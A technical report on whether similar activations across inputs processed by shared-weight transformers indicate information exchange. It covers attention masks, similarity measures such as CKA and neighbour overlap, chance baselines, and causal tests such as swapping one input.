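# Feature similarity and feature integration in transformers that process several inputs with the same weights

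## Streams, shared weights and the routes between inputs

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's language models and many systems that process images. One transformer often uses the same learned parameters, its weights, to process several inputs, such as a sentence and its translation, a question and a document, or two photographs of one room. Researchers frequently find that the network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way, are very similar for different inputs. This can happen because information passed from one input to the other inside the network, or because the network applied the same function separately to inputs that already had something in common.

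Two photographs show the same chair, one from the front and one from the side. The same image network processes both, cutting each into small square patches and computing a vector (a list of numbers) for every patch. The vector for the left armrest in the front view is closest to the vector for the left armrest in the side view. A reader might well infer from this that the network compared the photographs and found the armrest in both.

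In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), researchers obtain such matches without a trained matching component. They divide each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, compute the similarity of all 256 patches in one view to all 256 in the other, and pick the most similar patch for each. In a related test, *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large image encoder, reports a recall of 64.4% for points on one object seen from different viewpoints, and 58.7% for corresponding points on two different objects of the same class. An encoder of this sort processes one photograph at a time, and the only comparison happens afterwards in the evaluators' code, so the reader's inference is wrong here. Other networks do pass information between photographs, and patches match there too. The first step is therefore to establish where information can pass from one input to another inside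 a transformer.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer works on tokens, which are word fragments in text and patches in an image. It turns each token into a vector, which has 512 entries in the base model of *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector it received. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the sum of a token's starting vector and all the layer outputs added so far the token's residual stream. In this report, "stream" alone means all the activations that belong to one input, so a photograph with 256 patches has one stream, which contains 256 residual streams.

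A standard layer has two steps. The feed-forward step transforms a token's vector $x$ as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2,$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are weights. Vaswani and colleagues apply it to each position "separately and identically". Only $x$ enters the formula, so this step cannot carry anything from one token to another, and therefore not from one input to another. It does give identical outputs for identical vectors, wherever those vectors come from.

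Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. The network multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and stacks these into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ with one row per token. It then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V.$$

Each entry of $QK^{\top}$ is a score for a pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with $d$. The mask $M$ then adds either 0 or $-\infty$ to each score. Softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each row and rescaling it to sum to 1. Since the exponential of $-\infty$ is 0, a masked pair has a weight of exactly zero. Multiplying by $V$ gives each token a weighted average of values, and a token "attends to" another when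 the other token's value has nonzero weight in that average.

Elhage and colleagues rearrange this computation to separate the step that mixes tokens. One attention head (a layer runs several in parallel) adds $\sum_j w_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$ to token $i$'s residual stream, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ act on each vector separately, so only the weights $w_{ij}$ mix tokens. In a standard transformer, one input can therefore affect another during a run only if some of these weights link their tokens. Sequences that merely share a batch, the group that a computer processes at one time, have no such link, but *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2026) adds a block that creates one.

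### How the mask opens and closes a route

Put an input A with tokens a1 and a2 and an input B with tokens b1 and b2 into one sequence. $M$ now has four rows, for the tokens that attend, and four columns, for the tokens to which they attend. Most language models use a causal mask, under which a token attends to itself and to earlier tokens:

| | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
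| **a2** | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| **b1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four zeros at the bottom left let B's tokens draw on A's, and the four $-\infty$ entries at the top right prevent A's tokens from drawing on B's. This holds at any depth, because the vector of a2 in layer 10 depends only on a1 and a2 in layer 9, which depend on the same two tokens in layer 8, and so on down to the input. Replacing B with any other text therefore leaves A's activations unchanged, whereas replacing A can change B's activations in every layer after the first attention step. Swapping the order of the inputs reverses the direction of influence. With no mask, as in the encoder of the original transformer, each input's tokens can draw on the other's.

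Setting the bottom-left entries to $-\infty$ as well closes the route completely, even though A and B are still in one sequence. Developers do this when they pack many documents into one long training sequence to make full use of their hardware. *Regret Pre-training* (2026) gives the rule as $M_{ij}=-\infty$ whenever $\phi(i)\neq\phi(j)$, where $\phi(i)$ is the number of the document containing position $i$. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same restriction in sequences of 16K tokens. Its developers also restart the position numbers at each document boundary, so B's position numbers don't depend on the length of A.

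Whether the route between unrelated documents is open makes some difference in practice. *KORMo* (2025), a paper on a Korean language model, reports an average benchmark score of 44.48% with the document mask and 43.38% with the plain causal mask. A gap of about one point in a single comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the usual explanation that unrelated neighbours add noise.

Blocking attention between two inputs in one layer does not guarantee that no information passes between them. *Uni-LaDiR* (2026), a method for reasoning over several kinds of data, applies its mask restrictions at every layer because the hidden information could otherwise arrive through other tokens' activations. If the mask blocks input B from attending to input A, but lets a third input C attend to A and lets B attend to C, A's content can reach B within two layers. The mask keeps A's content from B only if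 no chain of permitted attention leads from A to B.

A route is any operation through which one stream can affect another. Attention is the most common route. A separate run is a forward pass (one pass through the network from input to output) with only one stream. A joint run has several streams and at least one open route.

### Three ways to process two inputs

The oldest arrangement keeps the runs separate. According to *IO Transformer* (2024), Bromley and colleagues introduced it for checking signatures. Twin networks with the same weights, hence the name "Siamese" network, each process one signature, and their outputs are then compared. A current example is the embedding model in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It turns a text, an image, a video or a mixture of them into one vector, taken from the last token's final activations. The similarity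 of two such vectors scores how well a document fits a search query. The query and document never share an attention matrix, so there is no entry of $M$ to examine.

Another arrangement encodes the inputs separately and then connects them by cross-attention, in which the queries come from one stream and the keys and values from another. Wang, Leroy and colleagues (2023), in *DUSt3R*, use it to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from two photographs $I^1$ and $I^2$. One shared encoder first computes $F^1=\mathrm{Encoder}(I^1)$ and $F^2=\mathrm{Encoder}(I^2)$. Two decoders take over from there, and every decoder block receives the current tokens of both photographs:

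$$G^1_i=\mathrm{DecoderBlock}^1_i(G^1_{i-1},G^2_{i-1}),\qquad G^2_i=\mathrm{DecoderBlock}^2_i(G^2_{i-1},G^1_{i-1}).$$

In a network like this, the interpretation of feature similarity depends heavily on where it is measured. $F^1$ and $F^2$ come from separate runs, so any similarity between them arose without exchange between the inputs. Similarity between $G^1_i$ and $G^2_i$ may come partly from exchange, or it may be left over from the encoder.

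Cross-attention can also run one way only. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lychee-Reranker*, rank text passages by their relevance to a query. Their encoder processes each passage in advance, and a decoder later processes the query $X$ together with the stored passage activations $H_p$. It computes queries from $X$ alone, and keys and values from both:

$$Q=XW_Q,\qquad K=[X;H_p]\,W_K,\qquad V=[X;H_p]\,W_V.$$

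With $m$ query tokens and $n$ passage tokens, the mask has $m$ rows and $m+n$ columns. The passage has columns but no rows, so query tokens can attend to it, and the stored passage stays the same for every query.

The remaining arrangement puts everything into one joint sequence. Li and colleagues do so in their reranker, which has the same backbone as their embedding model. An instruction comes first, then the query, then the document, and the score is the model's probability of answering "yes" or "no" to the question whether the document fits. The backbone uses causal attention, so the document's tokens can draw on the query's but not the other way round, and the position that produces the answer can draw on both. (Li and colleagues describe this as cross-attention between query and document. The term is looser there than in DUSt3R, since both inputs sit in one sequence.)

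Compute is a large factor in choosing between joint and separate encoding. With a joint sequence, the network must process every passage again for every query, as Zhao and colleagues point out, while separately encoded passages can be reused. Sharing weights does not determine which method a model uses or whether there is a route between the streams. *SemVLP* (2021), an early model for images with text, uses one shared transformer in both ways. On some passes it encodes the image and the text as a joint sequence, and on others it encodes them separately and connects them through an added cross-attention module.

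### Similarity, exchange and integration

Let $h_A(a,b)$ and $h_B(a,b)$ be the activations of streams A and B at some layer when the inputs are $a$ and $b$.

*Feature similarity* is closeness of $h_A$ and $h_B$ by a stated measure. It is a fact about two sets of numbers, however they arose.

*Exchange* from B to A means that A's activations change when only input B changes: for some $b$ and $b'$,

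$$h_A(a,b)\neq h_A(a,b'),$$

with $a$ and the weights fixed. Exchange has a direction, as the causal mask shows, and it requires more than an open route, because a network may give the available link a negligible weight. Nor can a single run establish it. An experimenter has to change something and run the network again, either by replacing input B or by intervening inside, for instance with attention knockout, which blocks chosen attention links, or activation patching, which overwrites activations with ones recorded in another run.

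*Integration* is the use of exchanged or jointly read information so that the result $y(a,b)$ depends on the inputs together. The contrast is with additive combination, $y(a,b)=f(a)+g(b)$, where each input makes its own contribution and no term depends on both. Suppose a network has to give a high score when two photographs show the same chair and a low one when they show different chairs. With chairs 1 and 2, a sum cannot do it, because

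$$y(1,1)+y(2,2)=f(1)+f(2)+g(1)+g(2)=y(1,2)+y(2,1).$$

The matching pairs get the same total as the mismatched ones. Some term has to depend on both photographs.

Exchange and integration can each occur without the other. A similarity score computed from two separate runs depends on both inputs jointly, but only the final comparison combines them, so neither stream affects the other. Conversely, information from B can enter stream A and have no effect on the result, or only an additive one.

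All of this concerns run time. Inputs also influence each other's future processing during training, through the weights. Li and colleagues train their embedding model contrastively, which means that they adjust the weights until matching queries and documents get similar vectors and mismatched ones do not. They also distil a reranking model into it, so judgements that a network made while it had query and document in one sequence help to shape an encoder that handles them one at a time. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, work out what an idealised contrastive learner ends up with. The inner product of its vectors for $x_a$ and $x_b$ equals, up to an offset and a scale,

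$$\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)},$$

a measure of how much more often the two occur together in the training data than chance would predict. A photograph and its caption can thus get similar vectors in separate runs because many such pairs shaped the weights. The caption still has no effect on the photograph's activations at run time.

### Three measures of similarity

For two vectors $u$ and $v$, cosine similarity is

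$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. It requires both vectors to use the same coordinates, which is a natural assumption when the same weights produced them at the same layer.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole collections. Let the rows of $X$ be one stream's activations for $n$ examples, say $n$ English sentences, and the rows of $Y$ those for their $n$ partners, say the French translations, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version of the measure that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for neural networks is

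$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect it asks whether sentences that lie close together in $X$ have translations that lie close together in $Y$. CKA ignores rotations of either collection and its overall scale, so it can equal 1 even when every English vector points away from its French partner. Kornblith and colleagues also note that the quantity in the numerator, in its general form, does not estimate mutual information. A high CKA is not an amount of information that two streams share, still less an amount that passed between them.

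Nearest-neighbour overlap keeps only local structure. For each example $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in $X$, call that set $N^X_k(i)$, and do the same in $Y$. The score is

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N^X_k(i)\cap N^Y_k(i)\right|.$$

The mutual nearest-neighbour measure ignores the order of the $k$ neighbours, their distances and everything outside the $k$. Huh and colleagues chose it, with $k=10$, after CKA had shown only a very weak trend of alignment between models, so whether models appear similar can depend on the measure.

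Raw scores also need a baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the standard CKA score of two unrelated collections is above zero and grows with the ratio of vector length to number of examples. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports cases where adding noise or shuffling pairs raised the CKA score, but a debiased version of CKA avoided this problem. Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for the 1,024 image–caption pairs that Huh and colleagues used. But the overlap score depends on $k$, and is always 1 when $k$ includes the whole collection, as *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) observes.

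Gröger and colleagues use a remedy that works for any measure. They repeatedly shuffle the rows of $Y$ so that the pairs no longer correspond, recompute the score each time, and measure how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. Anyone who reports the best match across all pairs of layers has to repeat the search on the shuffled data, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. When Gröger and colleagues applied this method to vision and language models, most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared, while the overlap of neighbours stayed well above chance. Those models had separate weights and processed their inputs in separate runs.

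## Why similar activations do not show that information was exchanged

Separate vision and language models represent similar sets of items as neighbours, and exchange cannot explain this because the models are not connected. There is even more reason to expect similar activations without exchange when a single network processes two related inputs with the same weights.

### The premises

Suppose that a network processes inputs $a$ and $b$ in separate runs.

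1. The network applies the same function $f$ to both inputs, so the activations are $h_A=f(a)$ and $h_B=f(b)$.
2. The inputs share content.
3. The function $f$ maps inputs with related content to nearby activations.
4. Therefore $h_A$ and $h_B$ are close together.

Exchange doesn't enter at any step. The argument leaves open whether exchange took place in some joint run of the same network, but it makes similarity poor evidence for it. Similar activations favour exchange only if they are more probable with exchange than without, which is to say only if

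$$\frac{P(\text{similar}\mid\text{exchange})}{P(\text{similar}\mid\text{no exchange})}$$

is well above 1. If the premises already put the denominator at 0.95, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and the observation should hardly change anyone's mind.

Two inputs are guaranteed to pass through the same function when the same weights process both from the raw input to the layer where the researcher measures. Sharing only part of the network does not guarantee this. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that compresses recordings of human movement into short codes. Two small input networks, called adapters, have their own weights and feed one shared encoder. In the strictest test, both adapters received identical recordings, but a recording's code from one adapter was closest to the same recording's code from the other adapter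 in only 5.9–17.7% of cases. Although the encoder was shared, each adapter and the encoder together formed a different function. When both inputs sit in one sequence, their position numbers can have a similar but milder effect.

Shared content is a property of the inputs, and researchers often know about it in advance because they chose the inputs, such as two photographs of one chair or a sentence and its translation. Inputs can share content even when their raw numbers differ. For example, an English sentence and its French translation have few tokens in common.

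The argument depends mostly on the claim that $f$ maps related content to nearby activations. Not every function does this; a cryptographic hash gives unrelated outputs for two files that differ in one letter. Neural networks tend to preserve similarity much better, to some extent even before training. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, could read a simple property of the input from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Training then brings the activations closer together for inputs that are alike in ways that matter for the task, as contrastive training does with a photograph and its caption. One can check the claim for a particular network by running the inputs separately and measuring how close their activations are.

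### A worked example

Let every activation vector be the sum of three perpendicular parts. The part $c$ is common to all inputs and has squared length 5. The part $s$ represents the content that two related inputs share and has squared length 4. The part $p$ represents private detail, which belongs to one input only, and has squared length 1. Perpendicular vectors have a dot product of zero, so each activation has squared length $5+4+1=10$, and only matching parts contribute to the dot product of two activations. With no exchange,

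$$\cos_{\text{related}}=\frac{5+4}{10}=0.9,\qquad \cos_{\text{unrelated}}=\frac{5}{10}=0.5.$$

The 0.5 comes entirely from $c$. Subtracting the average activation removes $c$ and leaves a similarity of $4/5=0.8$ for related inputs and 0 for unrelated ones. The related pair is still highly similar, even though the streams exchanged no information.

Now open a route, and let each stream add half of the other's private detail:

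$$h_A=c+s+p_A+\tfrac12 p_B,\qquad h_B=c+s+p_B+\tfrac12 p_A.$$

The dot product rises to $5+4+\tfrac12+\tfrac12=10$ and each squared length to $10.25$, so the cosine is $10/10.25$, or about 0.98. Exchange has made the streams more alike, but a more closely related pair of inputs, with squared lengths of 5, 5 and 0.25 for the three parts, gives the same cosine without any exchange.

Exchange can also make the streams less alike. Suppose the network has to encode only what is new in the second photograph, so stream B uses information from stream A to remove the content already represented there. Then $h_B=c+p_B$, with squared length 6, and the cosine falls to $5/\sqrt{10\cdot 6}$, or about 0.65. Exchange can even leave the cosine unchanged. If the two streams swap all their private details, so that $h_A=c+s+p_B$ and $h_B=c+s+p_A$, the cosine is still 0.9.

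| Inputs | Exchange | Cosine | Cosine without the common part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | none | 0.50 | 0 |
| Related | none | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Related | each stream adds half of the other's private detail | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Related | the streams trade private details | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Related | B removes the content it finds in A | 0.65 | 0 |

The private part is small here, but there is evidence that small details can matter in real networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on 32 binary inputs to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network got both right on every test example, but the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the examples were plotted along the two main directions of variation, they formed two clusters that depended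 only on the easy answer. If a detail like the hard answer crossed from one stream to another, it could determine the network's output while barely changing a similarity score.

### What chance produces, and what survives correction

Unrelated inputs have a cosine of 0.5 in the example because of the part common to all activations. CKA subtracts the average first, so its positive score for unrelated collections needs another explanation, which Gröger and colleagues derive. Take $n$ examples and two unrelated sets of vectors, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ independent entries of unit variance. The true covariance between an entry of one set and an entry of the other is zero, but in a finite sample its expected square is $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_xd_y$ such pairs of entries, so the sample cross-covariance matrix $\tilde C$ satisfies

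$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

After normalisation, CKA has a chance level of the order of $d/n$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $n$ is the number of examples. Longer vectors also inflate genuine similarity. Gröger and colleagues analyse a model with Gaussian data in which two representations have a true CKA of 0.25, but their measured CKA approaches 1 as $d$ grows and $n$ stays fixed.

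Searching for the best pair of layers inflates scores further. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs. Gröger and colleagues show that, for $M$ pairs, the expected gap between the highest chance score and a typical one grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. Deeper models have more pairs to search, and often wider layers as well.

Their shuffling correction replaces a raw score $s$ with

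$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that only about 5% of the scores from shuffled pairs exceed. Each shuffle applies to every layer at once. In simulations with unrelated data the corrected score stayed at zero for every width and depth tested.

Gröger and colleagues used the correction to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how well one collection can be rotated onto another, but stayed near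 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which examples are near which, but not on the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* argues that less of the similarity between models survives. When the collection searched for neighbours grew from 1,024 image–text pairs to 15 million, the overlap between the vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, a vision model's neighbours for a photograph of a car might be cars in the same pose, while a language model's neighbours for the caption might be captions about the same make. Overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The paper concludes that the models share coarse categories, and that the "local" agreement in the smaller collection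 was already coarse.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models converge on which examples are related to each other, and that this convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The paper compares minimum spanning trees, the sets of $n-1$ links that connect all $n$ examples with the smallest total length. After the same correction, the overlap between these trees also rises with capability. Agreement weakens as the comparison requires distances to match more closely.

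Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question both results. They find that about 88% of the links shared by the two trees join nearest neighbours, so tree overlap largely repeats neighbour overlap. They also show that the correction can remove a trend, because the chance level of the best-matching layers sometimes grows with model size at least as fast as the raw score. After correction, the correlation between CKA and model size fell from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. The LLaMA-1 reversal is weak evidence alone because it is based on three model sizes. But at fixed layers, with the preprocessing that Huh and colleagues used, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families tested. Shi and colleagues regard global convergence as an open question, which seems right.

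None of these papers disputes that separately trained vision and language models have matching coarse neighbourhoods far more often than expected by chance. These models cannot exchange information, so a similarity score above chance is not enough to show that an exchange took place.

### Why shuffling cannot isolate exchange

The shuffling correction tests the hypothesis that two sets of activations are unrelated. Activations can be related because their inputs share content or because information was exchanged, and shuffling the stored pairs breaks both relationships, so the test cannot distinguish them. In the worked example, related inputs with no exchange have a cosine of 0.9 when correctly paired and 0.5 when shuffled. The test therefore gives a clear positive result even though no information was exchanged, and adding more shuffles would not change this.

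Comparing the average cosines of correct and shuffled pairs can also miss an exchange of information. When stream B removes the content that it finds in A, every B vector is $c+p_B$, which has a cosine of about 0.65 with any A vector. Correct and shuffled pairs then have about the same average cosine, so the comparison shows no relationship even though B's activations depend on A.

Shuffling within groups makes the comparison stricter. Gröger and colleagues recommend this for clustered data, where the examples are not interchangeable. With photographs of furniture, a researcher could shuffle chairs only among chairs, so that a positive result no longer reflects merely that both photographs show a chair. But two photographs of the same chair still have more in common than photographs of two different chairs, and using finer groups does not remove the similarity specific to each pair.

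Shuffling starts only after the network has finished running, so re-pairing the stored activations doesn't change whatever A contributed to B's. To test for exchange, an experimenter has to run the network again with A fixed and B replaced (the partner swap).

An older correction tries to remove the shared content itself. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat similarity among the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two sets of activations look alike. They made two scrambled networks by separately adding strong random noise to all the weights of a trained image network. On 20 images, the first layers of the scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the trained network and a version fine-tuned on similar images. Images with similar pixels have similar first-layer activations in almost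 any network, so CKA can be high even between scrambled networks.

Cui and colleagues compute a matrix $K^0$ of similarities between the raw images and a matrix $K$ of similarities between their activations. They then subtract the part of $K$ that $K^0$ predicts,

$$K-\hat\alpha K^0,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the coefficient of a linear regression, and compute CKA from the remainders. The order reversed, with 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the trained pair.

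This is a sensible way to find out what training has added beyond pixel similarity, but it doesn't isolate the effect of exchanging information. Pixel similarity captures little of what a front view and a side view of a chair have in common, and a sentence and its translation have no pixels to compare. A researcher could build $K^0$ from human judgements of meaning instead, but the remainder would still contain every similarity that the network extracts and the judges miss. The similarity of 0.72 was also measured between two networks that were not connected when they processed the images.

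### Do separately trained networks make shared weights irrelevant?

Shared weights may still explain some kinds of similarity, even if networks with different weights also produce similar representations. If one fixed rotation turns every vector in one collection into its partner in another, the two collections have the same geometry but different coordinates. CKA and neighbour overlap then both equal 1, but the cosine between partners can have any value. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn makes the cosine 0 for every pair.

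Networks trained separately often learn roughly the same geometry in different coordinates. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes several networks trained from scratch on the same handwritten digits. The distances between digits were approximately the same in all of them, but the coordinates differed. Similarly, a rotation can align the vectors of models that each learned a single language. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) concludes that cosine similarity compares vectors within one space and can't be used directly between independently trained spaces.

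In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared encoders that turn a text into one vector. When two encoders were built on different base models, their vectors for the same text had average cosines between −0.03 and 0.04. The researchers then trained a translator between the two vector spaces without showing it any matching pairs, and the translated vectors had cosines of 0.74–0.87 with their targets. Vectors from three encoders built on the same base model, BERT, had cosines of 0.38–0.68 without translation, plausibly because the encoders had started from the same weights.

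Similar data and training can be enough to produce high CKA or neighbour overlap, even without shared weights or any exchange of information. A high cosine between raw activations also requires common coordinates, which usually come from shared weights. The motion study by Brito and colleagues fits this account. Fitting a linear comparison on 20,942 matching pairs raised the rate of correct matches from at most 17.7% to over 99.6%, so the two adapters had produced corresponding codes in different coordinates. The training objective did not favour common coordinates, because reordering the entries of a code or flipping their signs does not increase the loss if the decoder reverses the change.

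If similar geometry can arise even without shared weights, it is weaker evidence of information exchange than the critic's opponents supposed.

### Is learning a common code already integration?

One can also object that a network with one code for English and French, or for photographs and captions, has already integrated them, because learning that code required information from both. This objection has some merit, since captions do influence an image encoder's weights during contrastive training.

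But those weights are fixed by the time a new photograph arrives, and a caption processed in a separate run cannot affect the photograph's activations. Brito and colleagues give an unusually clear example. When one adapter received the recordings in a format based on joint rotations, only 64 matching pairs in training were enough to reach a direct match rate of 88.4–90.3%. Their encoder processes each frame separately, so no information passes between successive frames or between recordings. The pairs changed the coordinates by changing the weights during training, and the high similarity at run time involved no exchange.

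Suppose the side view of a chair shows a crack in a back leg that is hidden in the front view. A network may learn during training that chairs of this design often crack there, and its activations for the front view may reflect that expectation. But those activations cannot reflect whether this particular chair is cracked unless information from the side view reaches them. If the learned code is called "integration", this transfer of information between views needs a different name.

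### Common input in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem. Two neurons may fire together because one is connected to the other or because both receive the same input. The same ambiguity arises in hyperscanning, the recording of several people's brains at once. Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, compares the possibilities to pendulum clocks, which can swing in step because they influence each other, because one drives the other, because something outside drives both, or because they run at the same rate. Burgess then took electrical recordings of people measured separately and analysed them as if they came from interacting pairs. Common measures still indicated connections, because the same experimental conditions had made the brain rhythms alike. Burgess points out that these similarities are real, so a stricter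 statistical threshold doesn't remove them. *Studying naturalistic human communication using dual-EEG and audio-visual recordings* recommends a common control, comparing real pairs with re-paired ones. The results of this control also need careful interpretation, because simulations in *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* suggest that shuffling lowers synchrony mostly by disturbing the timing of responses, and only marginally by breaking the match in information content. Novembre and Iannetti (2021), in *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can*, argue that recordings alone cannot show whether synchrony helps people to interact or follows from similar input. They propose stimulating both brains to change the synchrony directly and measuring the effect on the interaction.

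## Experiments that separate the two explanations

An experimenter can easily run input A through a neural network as often as necessary, change only input B, and compare A's activations number by number. Neuroscientists who suspect that two brains are merely responding to the same input cannot run the equivalent test, because they cannot return one person to exactly the same state and replace the other.

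### The exchange effect

Let $h_A(a,b)$ again be A's activations at some layer when the inputs are $a$ and $b$. The exchange effect of B on A is the distance between A's activations under two versions of B, relative to their length, with A held fixed:

$$E(a;\,b,b')=\frac{\lVert h_A(a,b)-h_A(a,b')\rVert}{\lVert h_A(a,b)\rVert}.$$

In separate runs, the network computes $h_A=f(a)$, which does not depend on $b$. Both terms in the numerator are then $f(a)$, so the effect is zero even if $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are almost identical.

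The exchange effect also detects cases that similarity scores miss. In the worked example with three perpendicular parts, two streams could trade their private details while the cosine stayed at 0.9. If another related input replaces B, A's activations change from $c+s+p_B$ to $c+s+p_{B'}$. The difference has squared length 2, which gives an exchange effect of $\sqrt{2/10}$, or about 0.45. Shuffling showed no relationship when stream B removed the content it found in A. But if an unrelated input replaces A, stream B has nothing to remove, and its activations change from $c+p_B$ to $c+s+p_B$. The effect of A on B is therefore $2/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.82.

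Measurements in separate runs are not always exactly zero, because computers round. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which slightly changes the rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three language models on identical texts and changed only the batch size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the activations at the last prompt token moved by a median relative distance of 0.005 to 0.013, depending on the model. In the 32-bit format, the median was about 0.0000005 for one model, while at least 99.9% of the vectors in the other two were identical to the last bit. An exchange effect of 0.01 could therefore be entirely rounding error in bfloat16, but would be far above the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. It is safest to measure the rounding error directly, by running the same pair $(a,b)$ twice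 under the conditions of the experiment.

Experimenters should also supply the text instead of letting the model generate it. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing only the batch size caused the model to generate a different token within the first 20 tokens in 25% of cases. After that token, the activations in those cases differ because the texts differ.

### Running A alone and with B

The simplest test compares stream A's activations when it is processed alone with its activations when it is processed together with stream B. If the two streams are alike only because the same function processed related content, A's activations are the same in both runs. If B affects A, the activations differ between runs.

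The separate run and the joint run must differ only in whether B is present. In a model with a causal mask, B must come before A to affect A's activations, and this shifts A's position numbers. If B has 100 tokens, a 20-token A moves from positions 1–20 to positions 101–120, so the separate run should also place A at 101–120. The prompt should match too, because an instruction such as "Compare these two texts" may change A's activations if only the joint run begins with it.

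Even a well-matched difference doesn't prove that B's content reached A. Since each token's attention weights sum to 1, B's tokens take a share $\beta$ of the weight that A's tokens would otherwise divide among themselves. For one attention head in the first layer, the output at one of A's tokens is

$$o_{\text{joint}}=(1-\beta)\,o_{\text{separate}}+\beta\,\bar v_B,$$

where $\bar v_B$ is the weighted average of B's values. Suppose that $\beta=0.3$ and $\bar v_B=0$. The output is then 30% shorter than in the separate run, although B added nothing to it. B's mere presence has diluted A's attention.

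Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, measured something similar in vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. They asked questions about one image and added five irrelevant ones, which lowered average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Five solid black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2 points. About a quarter of the loss thus occurred without any of the irrelevant pictures' content. (A black image is not quite nothing, since the network still computes activations for it.)

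*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, a method that can separate the two terms of the formula. It sets a token's value vector to zero but leaves its key and query unchanged, so the attention weights in that layer stay the same. The cosine distance between another token's normal and altered outputs then measures the zeroed token's influence on it. Zeroing all of B's values in the formula above leaves only $(1-\beta)\,o_{\text{separate}}$. The difference between this and the separate run is dilution, and the difference between this and the joint run is the contribution of B's values.

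### Replacing B

The partner swap keeps B present in both runs, so most of the dilution cancels. The experimenter runs the network on $(a,b)$ and $(a,b')$, with $b$ and $b'$ of equal length, and computes the exchange effect at every layer. Without exchange, the effect stays at the level of rounding error for any $b'$.

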